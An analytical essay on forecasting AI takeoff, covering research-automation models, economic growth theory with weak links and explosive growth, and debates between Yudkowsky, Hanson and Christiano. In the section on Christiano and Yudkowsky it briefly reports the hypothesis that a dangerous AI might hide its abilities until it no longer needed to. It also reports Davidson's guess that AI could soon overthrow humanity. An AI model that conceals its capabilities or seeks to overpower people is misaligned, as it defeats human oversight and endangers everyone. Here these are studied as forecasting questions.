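The AI Futures Model follows progress from today's systems to superintelligence in three stages. In the first, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company. In the second, AI acquires the "research taste" of the best human researcher, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the third, AI that does all the research improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The model defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over a typical professional, at virtually every cognitive task.

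The AI Futures Project focuses on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, because it expects a shortage of computing power to run them. Once coding is automated, writing more code helps less and less, but choosing better experiments gets more out of each one. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips. This happened in 38 per cent of simulations. With median settings, each doubling took about 20 per cent longer than the previous one. AI could still reach superintelligence in that case, because companies in the model can also keep adding computing power.

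The model requires an anchor, a measurement used to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate all coding. The original version used METR's time horizons. It converted their growth over time into growth per unit of effective compute, then extended that trend to a horizon judged long enough for full automation. Nobody knows how long that horizon is, or whether horizons will keep growing exponentially. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that controls how horizon growth accelerates could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

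Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more anchors, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They prefer uplift. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation corresponded to a 20-fold speedup. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If full automation instead required a 32-fold speedup, it would arrive less than four months later. The forecast is therefore much less sensitive to the chosen endpoint than one based on time horizons.

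The estimates of current uplift and its growth rate rely partly on surveys of AI companies' employees, and people judge their own productivity poorly. Lifland and colleagues point out that the growth rate would still be about right if employees always exaggerated to the same degree, but not if they exaggerated more as the tools improved. They find it somewhat encouraging that the three anchors gave similar dates. That agreement supports their estimate of when AI will automate coding, but not their assumptions about what happens next, because the later stages don't depend on the choice of anchor.

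METR built an alternative model with eight parameters to see which conclusions still hold in a simpler model. In it, AI never automates all research tasks, and the tasks left to people limit the whole process. When AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as effective, which is twice as effective at 50 per cent automation and 100 times at 99 per cent. Most of the simulations still produced between 300 and 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Very rapid progress therefore doesn't require full automation or a singularity, if computing power keeps growing as assumed. But most of this model's parameters are educated guesses too, and METR says it probably can't test the model on earlier years because AI automated so little research before 2025.

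### Data and judgement

The simulations use data mainly for past growth in computing power, staff, software efficiency and time horizons. Estimates of r start from such data but depend on how researchers adjust the data for a world with far more AI labour and no new chips. The initial speed-up, the improvement of research taste and the rate at which returns fall are mostly judgements. A probability such as 57 per cent therefore summarises the forecasters' assumptions, and running more simulations would not make it better supported.

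The physical limits on energy and chips are the best-established ceilings, but they matter only after a long industrial expansion. The software ceiling could matter within months of full automation, but estimates of it depend on several guesses about how much better than a brain a learning system could be.

Ho and Whitfill propose two experiments that would give better evidence on some of these inputs. One would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare what they discover, which would help show how far labour can replace computing power. The other would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. That test would show whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, but few organisations could afford to run it at full scale. Neither experiment would measure the software ceiling. The only direct evidence about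 the ceiling is further progress, which can prove that it is higher than the level already reached.

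## From capability to change in the wider world

Even a perfect forecast of AI capability would not be enough to predict how much the world will change as a result. To connect the two, economists usually treat the economy as a large collection of tasks and ask what happens to total output when machines take over some of them. The effect on output depends largely on how much each task relies on the others.

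### Tasks that hold one another back

Suppose a city takes ten days to issue a building permit, five for paperwork and five for inspecting the site. If AI makes the paperwork instant, the permit still takes five days, so the whole process is only twice as fast. The city could speed this up further by retraining its clerks as inspectors. If that doubles the number of inspectors and halves the inspection time, the permit takes two and a half days, four times as fast as at the start.

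Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They write output as

Y = A (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where X_i is the amount of task i that gets done, A is the general level of technology, and ρ (rho) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If ρ is negative, the tasks are complements, and even an infinite amount of some tasks yields only a finite output. The elasticity of substitution, which Whitfill and Wu tried to measure for researchers and computing power, is σ = 1/(1−ρ), so it is below 1 for complements.

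When machines make a product much cheaper, people buy more of it but spend less on it in total. Farming, for example, has become vastly more productive, and its share of the economy has fallen towards zero. Spending shifts to whatever remains hard to produce, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. They end up doing almost everything, yet growth settles at 2 per cent a year and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income.

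Fully automating the production of goods makes the growth rate rise without limit as technology improves, and fully automating research leads to singular growth. If σ is 1, which means tasks can replace one another more easily, singular growth is possible even while people still do some of the work.

### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of this kind to American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links" and set σ at 0.3. Charles Jones also published the 1995 research equation and worked on the 2017 paper.

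They begin with an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 1 per cent. Cognitive labour accounts for about a third of the economy by one estimate, and automating all of it would raise output by about 19 per cent.

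The gain depends heavily on the assumption that "nothing else changes", which means that the displaced cognitive workers produce nothing. If they moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the exponent in the formula would rise by 1, and the gain would be about 78 per cent. The table shows how many times larger output becomes if the freed workers and equipment stay idle and if they move.

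| Share automated | σ = 0.3, idle | σ = 0.3, moved | σ = 0.5, idle | σ = 0.5, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90 per cent | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99 per cent | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

The building permit example assumes that half the tasks are automated and σ is 0.5. Real workers would fall between the two extremes, since a programmer would need time to retrain as an electrician.

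Jones and Tonetti forecast how fast automation will spread by looking at how fast it spread in the past. Official statistics don't record its past spread, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one. By these estimates, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines' productivity at a given task rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers'. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points a year.

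They then simulated the future, with automation speeding up research and research leading to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a newer run of the fast case, which Jones (2026) presented in the May slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth is 13 per cent in 2040.

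Jones and Tonetti also varied the share of tasks that machines can never do. In the slower case, the share makes no visible difference for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task, but falls to a low rate if 3 per cent of tasks always need people. Even with decades of accurate data on output, people could not tell which of these economies they were living in.

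The slower case also rests on uncertain estimates. Growth in the model explodes if a measure of total feedback exceeds 1, and Jones and Tonetti put this measure at 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. With population growing 1 per cent a year, growth would climb very slowly to 19 per cent a year if the measure were 0.95, but to only 9 per cent if it were 0.90. The inputs are too uncertain to distinguish between such close values. If firms had automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and workers in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary.

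Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to different views of weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), responding to Jones and Tonetti in the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, expecting automation to come sooner than in even their fast case. Past automation can't settle the disagreement, since no earlier machine could take over cognitive work in general. But anyone who expects much faster growth has to explain what will happen to the last few per cent of tasks.

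### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against high confidence in that estimate.

Their main argument is the one Davidson made in 2021, that AI would turn labour into something people can buy more of. In their simplest model, output is

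Y = AK^β

where K is everything that investment can increase, including AI workers, and A is technology. Growth accelerates if β plus the returns to research effort exceeds 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for those returns in the American economy, so β has to exceed only 0.68. If doubling every input doubles output, β is 1. The later estimate of 0.25 by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho would raise the threshold only to 0.75.

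This shows that growth would speed up, but not that it would reach 30 per cent. For that they use a second calculation, which assumes no technological progress at all. Growth exceeds 30 per cent if the computing hardware and electricity for one AI worker cost less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. Assuming that AI matches the brain's efficiency, and that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, they put the cost at about $15,000 at 2023 prices. The economy would then have to invest about 20 per cent of its output, which is normal for a rich country. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of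 robots and the rise in chip prices that such enormous demand could cause.

In their third argument, Erdil and Besiroglu accept that there are weak links. If σ is 0.5 and AI automates 90 per cent of tasks, with workers and equipment moving to the rest, output rises a hundredfold, as in the table above. That is growth of about 58 per cent a year if it takes ten years, but about 12 per cent a year if it takes forty, which is well below their threshold. The formula assumes that AI is infinitely productive at the tasks it automates. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, so an economy would need far more chips to come close to this result.

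Weak links also delay most of the growth until automation is nearly complete. Suppose AI takes over 1 per cent of today's tasks each year under the same assumptions. Output grows by 2 per cent in the first year, 4 per cent in the fiftieth, 21 per cent in the ninetieth and 300 per cent in the ninety-ninth. Steady progress in automation could therefore produce decades of ordinary growth, then explosive growth. So small early economic effects are poor evidence about later ones, whichever side of this debate is right.

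Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and judged that those about regulation, scarce resources and slow automation were each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, and that built-up land could expand almost a hundredfold. If efficiency never improved, output growing at 30 per cent a year would use up a hundredfold margin in about 18 years, so these limits would shorten a period of explosive growth but not prevent it. On regulation, they point out that England tried to stop machines and skilled workers from leaving the country but failed to keep industrial technology from spreading. However, the spread took decades, and a similar delay could be enough to keep growth below 30 per cent.

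### Investment, robots and factories

Epoch AI, where both of them worked, later connected these steps in a simulation called *GATE* (2025). As in Davidson's 2023 model, more effective compute lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. GATE's forecast depends on what users assume about how much effective compute full automation needs, how strongly tasks depend on one another and how quickly companies can build factories. Users also choose whether displaced workers move to other tasks or leave the workforce. In the table above, that choice makes a tenfold difference when AI takes over 90 per cent of tasks.

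Some of GATE's simplifications make growth too fast and others make it too slow. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest and, in the standard version, knows exactly what the investment will achieve. Real investors would probably be more cautious. The model also ignores shortages of training data and ranks all tasks on one scale of difficulty, so it doesn't treat physical work as a separate problem. On the other hand, it leaves out all productivity growth unrelated to AI, which makes growth too slow.

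Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes an industrial feedback loop in which robots build factories that produce more robots. At first, AI would direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace those workers, and the stock of robots and factories might double about once a year using existing physical technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

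A one-year doubling time means growth of 100 per cent a year. The fastest precedent Erdil and Besiroglu cite is China, which sustained growth of about 10 per cent and briefly reached about 15 per cent. Unlike China's workforce, however, a robot workforce might be able to double in a year. The weak-links argument also applies to robots building robots. Robots that can make every part of a robot except its motors can multiply only as fast as the supply of motors grows.

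Much of the progress towards robots that can build more robots would be visible before any explosive growth. The most useful measurements would be how many hours of human labour go into each new robot, and how long a robot has to work to produce goods worth its own cost. If the human hours stay high while robots get cheaper, robot production still depends on human labour. The progress would show up much later in national output, because robots would at first be a tiny part of the economy.

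### Adoption as the slow step

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products as separate processes. Adoption is slow because people have to learn new skills and organisations have to change how they work. For example, factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took decades. Where mistakes can injure people, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further.

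Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why the number of users can be a misleading measure. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now old, but hours of use and the kind of work people hand over still matter more than how many people have tried it.

Their argument seems strongest for hospitals, courts and other institutions that have to answer for mistakes. It is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new system in their own research as soon as they have trained it. Companies might also need to reorganise less as AI improves. A company has to redesign its work around a tool that does half of someone's job, but it could give the whole job to a system that can do all of it, much as it would hire a remote worker.

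Slow adoption and weak links can both keep growth low. If slow adoption is the main limit, firms that have fully reorganised around AI should produce far more than competitors with the same staff and equipment, but if weak links are the main limit, those firms should gain only modestly because the remaining human tasks hold them back. Comparing these firms with their competitors would be more informative than national statistics, which combine adopters with everyone who hasn't adopted AI yet.

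### Why growth of 2 per cent can't last

People who doubt that AI will change economic growth often treat 2 per cent a year as the normal rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises an essay by Jones, notes that American income per person has grown at about that rate since 1870, through electrification, computers and the internet.

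Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker GiveWell, showed in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that the world economy can't keep growing at 2 per cent a year for very long by historical standards. After 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. After 10,000 years, each would have to support at least 10^16. People may find ways to create more value from the same matter, but they are very unlikely to create that much more.

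The calculation shows that the present trend has to end, but not when, or whether growth will speed up or slow down first. Growth could slow gradually over thousands of years without any dramatic change. If it sped up to 30 per cent a year, the economy would grow by the same factor in about 620 years, so an explosion would have to be brief. Karnofsky's argument is a good answer to anyone who rules out a great change because growth has been steady for 150 years. It does not support any particular forecast for this century, and no measurement made in 2026 could confirm or refute the argument.

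### What the economy shows in 2026

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, offers the most direct comparison of possible paths over the next few years. Its three scenarios differ in how much cognitive work AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them.

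| Scenario | American output in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6 per cent higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3 per cent higher |
| Extreme change | 32 per cent higher |

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15 per cent a year. Workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They compare this scenario with GATE and other models of AI-driven acceleration, but their model contains almost no research feedback, leaves out robots and stops in 2030, so it doesn't test the arguments for explosive growth. It shows that growth of 15 per cent would not require an intelligence explosion if AI could do enough cognitive work and people used it widely enough.

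Korinek and colleagues report that AI use has grown rapidly, but that its effects on the labour market have so far been fairly small in national statistics. This fits both the modest scenario and the beginning of the extreme one, because almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. National output and productivity are even harder to interpret. A year of strong growth could come from a business-cycle recovery or from spending on data centres, neither of which would show that AI had made the rest of the economy more productive.

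The 2026 figures count against Jones and Tonetti's fast case, in which American growth is already above 4 per cent a year at the start of the simulation, about twice the long-run rate. The small effects that Korinek and colleagues describe suggest that machines across the economy are not yet improving as fast as computers. The economy could still switch to that path later, once AI can do more.

More specific data could help sooner. Nordhaus's test of consumer spending would also work for AI. If AI gets cheaper and its share of spending falls, that would favour the weak-links models, while a rising share would favour Erdil and Besiroglu. Jones's slides show that income from computers is still only a few per cent of American output, although computers are everywhere. An investment boom can raise spending for a while in either case, so the test should measure what customers pay for AI services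 rather than what AI companies spend on chips. A good test of GATE would be whether each increase in effective compute lets AI take over as many paid tasks as the model predicts.

Wages could also help distinguish a slow path from a fast one. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Korinek and Suh, models a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. If machines can eventually do everything people can, wages collapse, and they may start to fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, cognitive wages in 2030 are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, while other wages are 34 per cent higher. A widening gap of this kind would be a clearer sign of rapid automation than average wages, which might barely change as the two groups diverged.

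Weak links also support Davidson's view that dangerous capabilities could arrive well before output rises. In a paper with the same title as his slides, Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI, because an economy has to strengthen nearly all of them before growth accelerates, but may speed up the harm, because an attacker has to break only one. AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone disable the financial system even if it had added very little to economic growth.

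## Analogies and thought experiments

An analogy applies the lesson of a familiar case to an unfamiliar one, and a thought experiment works out what would follow from an imagined situation. Unlike growth models, historical records and benchmarks, they don't start from measurements. They add no data about AI, but either can reveal that a forecaster has overlooked a possibility or holds inconsistent opinions.

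### The observer who had never seen a brain

In late 2008 Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the risks of superhuman AI. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, recalls that Hanson expected AI to bring gradual change, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky expected AI to leave humans far behind within a few years at most, perhaps within hours.

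In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined two observers who have watched the whole history of life up to the first humans but have never seen an intelligence. The Believer thinks that humans with language will soon design complicated machines in centuries rather than the hundreds of thousands of years that evolution needs. The Skeptic suggests that brains might be 50 per cent faster than evolution.

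The Skeptic reasons as a careful forecaster would, but wrongly concludes that brains won't bring about large changes. The past record reflects how fast evolution works, and brains design things in a different way. Most of the Skeptic's observations are accurate. The Skeptic notes that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without causing such changes, and that the best human product so far is a handaxe, which is much less impressive than a dividing cell. The Skeptic also argues that returns to bigger brains must diminish at some point, and can't see how brains would make anything without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins.

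The Believer also forecasts badly. Trying to be as bold as possible, he predicts that in a billion years brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in only a decade. He has the right idea about what will change, but this doesn't help him estimate the size of the change.

When a reader objected that this was only a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed, adding, "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He wanted to counter absurdity bias, the habit of dismissing a prediction because it sounds ridiculous. Another reader pointed out that the story is relevant to what is possible but not to what is probable. The story's starting point also helps its case, because a Believer who made the same speech about the brains of early fish would have been wrong for hundreds of millions of years.

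### Hanson's replies

Hanson questioned whether the barrier that kept chimpanzees from sharing in human success would exist for AI. Species can't easily exchange useful genes, so the first improvements to human brains could spread only as humans spread. But inventions also spread among humans by imitation and conversation, which has limited how far any inventor can get ahead. Hanson asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching other AIs in the same way, and why an AI would fight for an advantage when it could trade.

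Yudkowsky answered that the important discoveries would be improvements to the AI's own mind. A person can buy a better tool but can't install a better algorithm in their cortex, so humans would fall behind even if AIs shared everything with one another. He thought Hanson was treating a change in intelligence as an ordinary productivity gain, like the one from the computer mouse. Hanson preferred general concepts from economics to comparisons with single events. One of his chapters in the book of their debate is called "Abstraction, Not Analogy".

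Hanson's point about leaks is a good reason to doubt that one AI project would leave all the others behind. Google's recovery in 2026, after two rivals had seemed to be pulling away, fits this point well. But leaks are little evidence about how fast AI will progress overall, because discoveries that spread quickly to every developer could speed up the whole field. Hanson himself thought the next growth mode might double the economy within weeks.

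### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and others often make a more specific version of the argument about brains. They start from the premise that humans and chimpanzees are biologically similar. The two lineages separated about seven million years ago, 1.4 per cent of the 500 million years since complex animals became common, and the Skeptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue says they share 95 per cent of their genome. The second premise is that humans have had a vastly greater effect on the world, since they have built nuclear power stations and chimpanzees have built nothing comparable. It seems to follow that a small change in the design of a mind can produce a huge change in what it can do. Applying this to AI also requires assuming that similar small changes, with similarly large effects, exist among the designs AI developers are searching.

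Alexander adds that the number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The second increase changed the planet after the first had changed little, but a plot of neuron counts would have shown nothing special about the second.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also drew evidence from the growth of human ancestors' brains. A larger brain uses more energy, so natural selection should favour it only if the benefit of the extra capacity outweighs the extra energy use. Because brains kept growing, he inferred that the benefit of more brain tissue was rising, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. But this is evidence about reproductive success, and a larger brain could help someone outwit rivals or attract mates without making them proportionally better at research.

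### Culture, population and selection

Biology explains only part of the difference in effect. People with essentially modern brains lived by hunting and gathering for more than 100,000 years. Nuclear engineering also required writing, schools, trade and a population large enough to support specialists. Yudkowsky accepts that people needed these inventions, but stresses that they needed no new brain design. A brain that evolved for making handaxes and dealing with other people was general enough for nuclear physics. This is a good argument that abilities in many fields can emerge together, but a poor one for rapid change, because the largest effects took so long to appear.

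AI might not have to wait for knowledge to accumulate, since it can start from everything people have written down. But the same fact could mean that AI has already made the jump that culture allowed humans to make. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities took off because culture removed an unusual obstacle. Evolution passes on only genes, so most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies. Once people could teach one another, learning accumulated across generations. AI developers don't face that obstacle, because they can reuse the data, code and trained models from each generation in the next.

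AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes how culture could produce a jump even if brains improved smoothly. If a skill passes from one individual to the next and each attempt to copy it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, an average of ten individuals will have the skill before the chain breaks. The average rises to 20 at a 95 per cent success rate and to 100 at 99 per cent. Small gains in reliability therefore make culture much more useful once reliability is high. A reader objected that each skill has its own difficulty, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still rise gradually.

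Paul Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument is that chimpanzees who were slightly better at science or technology did not have more offspring as a result, so easy improvements to those abilities could go unused for millions of years. Once those abilities began to increase the number of offspring, progress was fast. Alexander compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years but forgets to hire anyone to sell them. Its sales soar when it opens a sales department, but few real companies would make that mistake. AI companies want useful systems and constantly test for usefulness, so Christiano expects them to make easy improvements as they become available.

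Ngo was only partly persuaded. He gave a 50 per cent chance that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and a 30 per cent chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. A reader multiplied these to get a 15 per cent chance that Christiano's reply works, and asked why Ngo had barely moved towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that by this stage he was no longer confident the argument was about the right thing, and that it left out most of the relevant considerations.

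Even if every premise held, one case could not establish a rate. The human jump happened once in 500 million years, once in the last two quadruplings of neurons, or once among millions of species, and each way of counting implies a different chance that the next step in AI will be a similar jump. Alexander tried matching AI history since 1955 to those 500 million years, which makes the seven million years between chimpanzee and human correspond to about one year of AI progress. He calls the comparison very forced, and evolution gives no reason to expect the two processes to run in proportion. The case is also not a random sample, since only a species that had already made the jump could be discussing it.

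### Christiano and Yudkowsky on jumps

The argument about chimpanzees belongs to a longer dispute about whether people can foresee what is coming from early trends. In 2018 Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output had been doubling about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires an average of 19 per cent a year.

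Christiano reasons that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to sell. Likewise, AI that speeds up AI research slightly should come before AI that speeds it up a lot. He doesn't rule out a jump, and Alexander reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

Yudkowsky argues that a system with 95 per cent of the necessary parts will have far less than 95 per cent of the effect. For example, nobody made a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also expects regulation to keep moderately useful AI out of much of the economy, and thinks a dangerous AI might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. Economic output could therefore stay on trend until disaster struck.

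Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how useful smooth trends are for forecasting. Alexander imagines an AI whose true intelligence triples every year on a scale like IQ. It produces a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15 and transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Although the growth is regular, nobody who saw only the early part would know which tripling was going to matter. Similarly, language models improved steadily at predicting text, but their prediction scores did not reveal the levels at which useful abilities would appear. Christiano replies that he is happy to predict gradual change in things people care about directly, such as revenue or the number of jobs AI can do, and that Yudkowsky should name a better measure if he rejects those.

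Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but if it leads to 1.001, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. Alexander doubts the comparison because AI has no obvious equivalent of losing neutrons. In growth theory, the rising difficulty of finding new ideas is one such equivalent. But reactors and AI research run on different timescales. At 1.001 neutrons per neutron, the reaction takes about 693 generations to double, which is fast only because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If a generation of AI took three months, doubling at the same multiplication factor would take about 173 years.

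Past cases give some support to both men. Chess programs improved steadily, while Go programs improved suddenly. Christiano explains the jump in Go by saying that few people had worked seriously on it before DeepMind did. He expects fewer surprises in fields where companies are already investing hundreds of billions of dollars. AI as a whole had reached that level of investment by 2026, yet the matrix multiplication record still jumped. This counts less against Christiano's claim than against the broader view that investment in AI makes progress smooth in every field, because companies had probably spent little on that particular problem.

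Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, checked Christiano's criterion against the history of world output by looking for times when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. After 1300, output doubled in 300 years, though it had not doubled in the previous 1,200. He did not count this case because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then declined. The ancient figures are so poor that such a search can find possible jumps but can't show how often real ones occur.

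Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a test, because both expected fairly steady growth in the near term. They finally bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win slightly more likely than Christiano did. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Alexander had suggested that a win should move people only a little towards Yudkowsky. Because their odds were similar, the result can't be strong evidence for either view.

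### What continuity would reveal

Early trends are more informative if Christiano is right. Suppose AI first makes research 10 per cent faster, then 50 per cent, then 100 per cent, with months or years between stages. Observers could measure how long each stage lasted and how much the next one added, and revise their forecasts before progress became very fast. They could also test weaker systems for the faults they feared in stronger ones. If Yudkowsky is right, the trend may be just as smooth and well measured, but the important event is crossing a threshold that observers can't locate from the trend. More precise measurements would improve the forecast only up to that threshold.

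However, continuous progress would not guarantee ample warning. Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, since any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but too steep to ski safely. People often confuse whether progress has gaps with how steep it is. The analogy separates the two questions but doesn't help estimate the steepness.

Christiano's criterion allows growth to accelerate very sharply. If the world economy grew by 3 per cent a year for three years and by 83 per cent in the fourth, it would have doubled over four years without doubling in any one of them. If it then doubled in the fifth year, his prediction would have come true after only one unusual year. He doesn't have this path in mind, but it shows how little warning a continuous path might provide.

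### A century in a decade

Forecasts such as "ten times faster" are hard to picture, and some thought experiments just restate them in concrete terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine that all the discoveries and inventions made between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and three months later the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum.

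If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse are concerned with the things that would not speed up. They suggest picturing a normal century of technological change with everyone awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed delays. The American drug regulator must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance, and if technology advanced at ten times its usual pace, those 15 days would bring 150 days' worth of new technology.

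Imagining a tenfold speed-up makes its consequences much easier to grasp, but provides no evidence that one will happen. For evidence, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on trends. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. If the two were equal at the start of a year, the total would be about 13 times as large by the end, and nearly all of it would come from AI.

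A larger research effort may not speed up technology by the same factor. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about half of productivity growth to additional capital and only about a tenth to private research and development. If the contribution from private research and development grew tenfold and nothing else changed, productivity would grow about 1.9 times as fast. In practice, new inventions would also attract investment. The compressed century thought experiment can't help to estimate the overall speed-up because it assumes one.

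### From hundreds of researchers to tens of millions

In 2023 Davidson described a thought experiment in which AI becomes able to replace the staff of an AI laboratory. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained a model can then run many copies of it. He estimated that the computers used to train GPT-4 could run it on about 300,000 tasks at once, at ten tokens (short pieces of text) per second on each task.

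Davidson then supposed that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and ten times as much training data. Training would take 100 times as much computing power, but running the model would take only ten times as much, so the number of simultaneous tasks would rise tenfold. After two generations, it would be about 30 million. If the model was then as good at AI research as an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would grow roughly 100,000-fold, from hundreds to tens of millions. He guessed that less than a year later, AI could be able to easily overthrow humanity.

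The useful part of the argument is the link between training and running a model, because it means the workforce would be large from the first day, unlike in a company that hires normally. But the example only works if the model can match experienced researchers. Davidson called the future model GPT-6, and the real GPT-6 still falls short of them on some tasks. His calculation also uses all the computers for thinking and leaves none for experiments.

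With 100,000 times as much labour, software progress would be about 32 times as fast, within a range from 6 to 1,000, according to the exponents that Davidson and Houlden later used for the response to extra labour. We can calculate the increase in labour fairly well, but the exponent that determines its effect is largely a matter of judgement.

### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to illustrate that effect in reverse. Most people find it hard to imagine how much an army of very fast researchers would achieve, but it may be easier to imagine how badly a company would do if its researchers were few and slow. The paper describes three companies with the same total amount of computing, measured in years of use of the H100, a common AI chip. The last row of the table is calculated from the others, counting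 a week as a fiftieth of a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median | Today's mixture | The world's 100 best |
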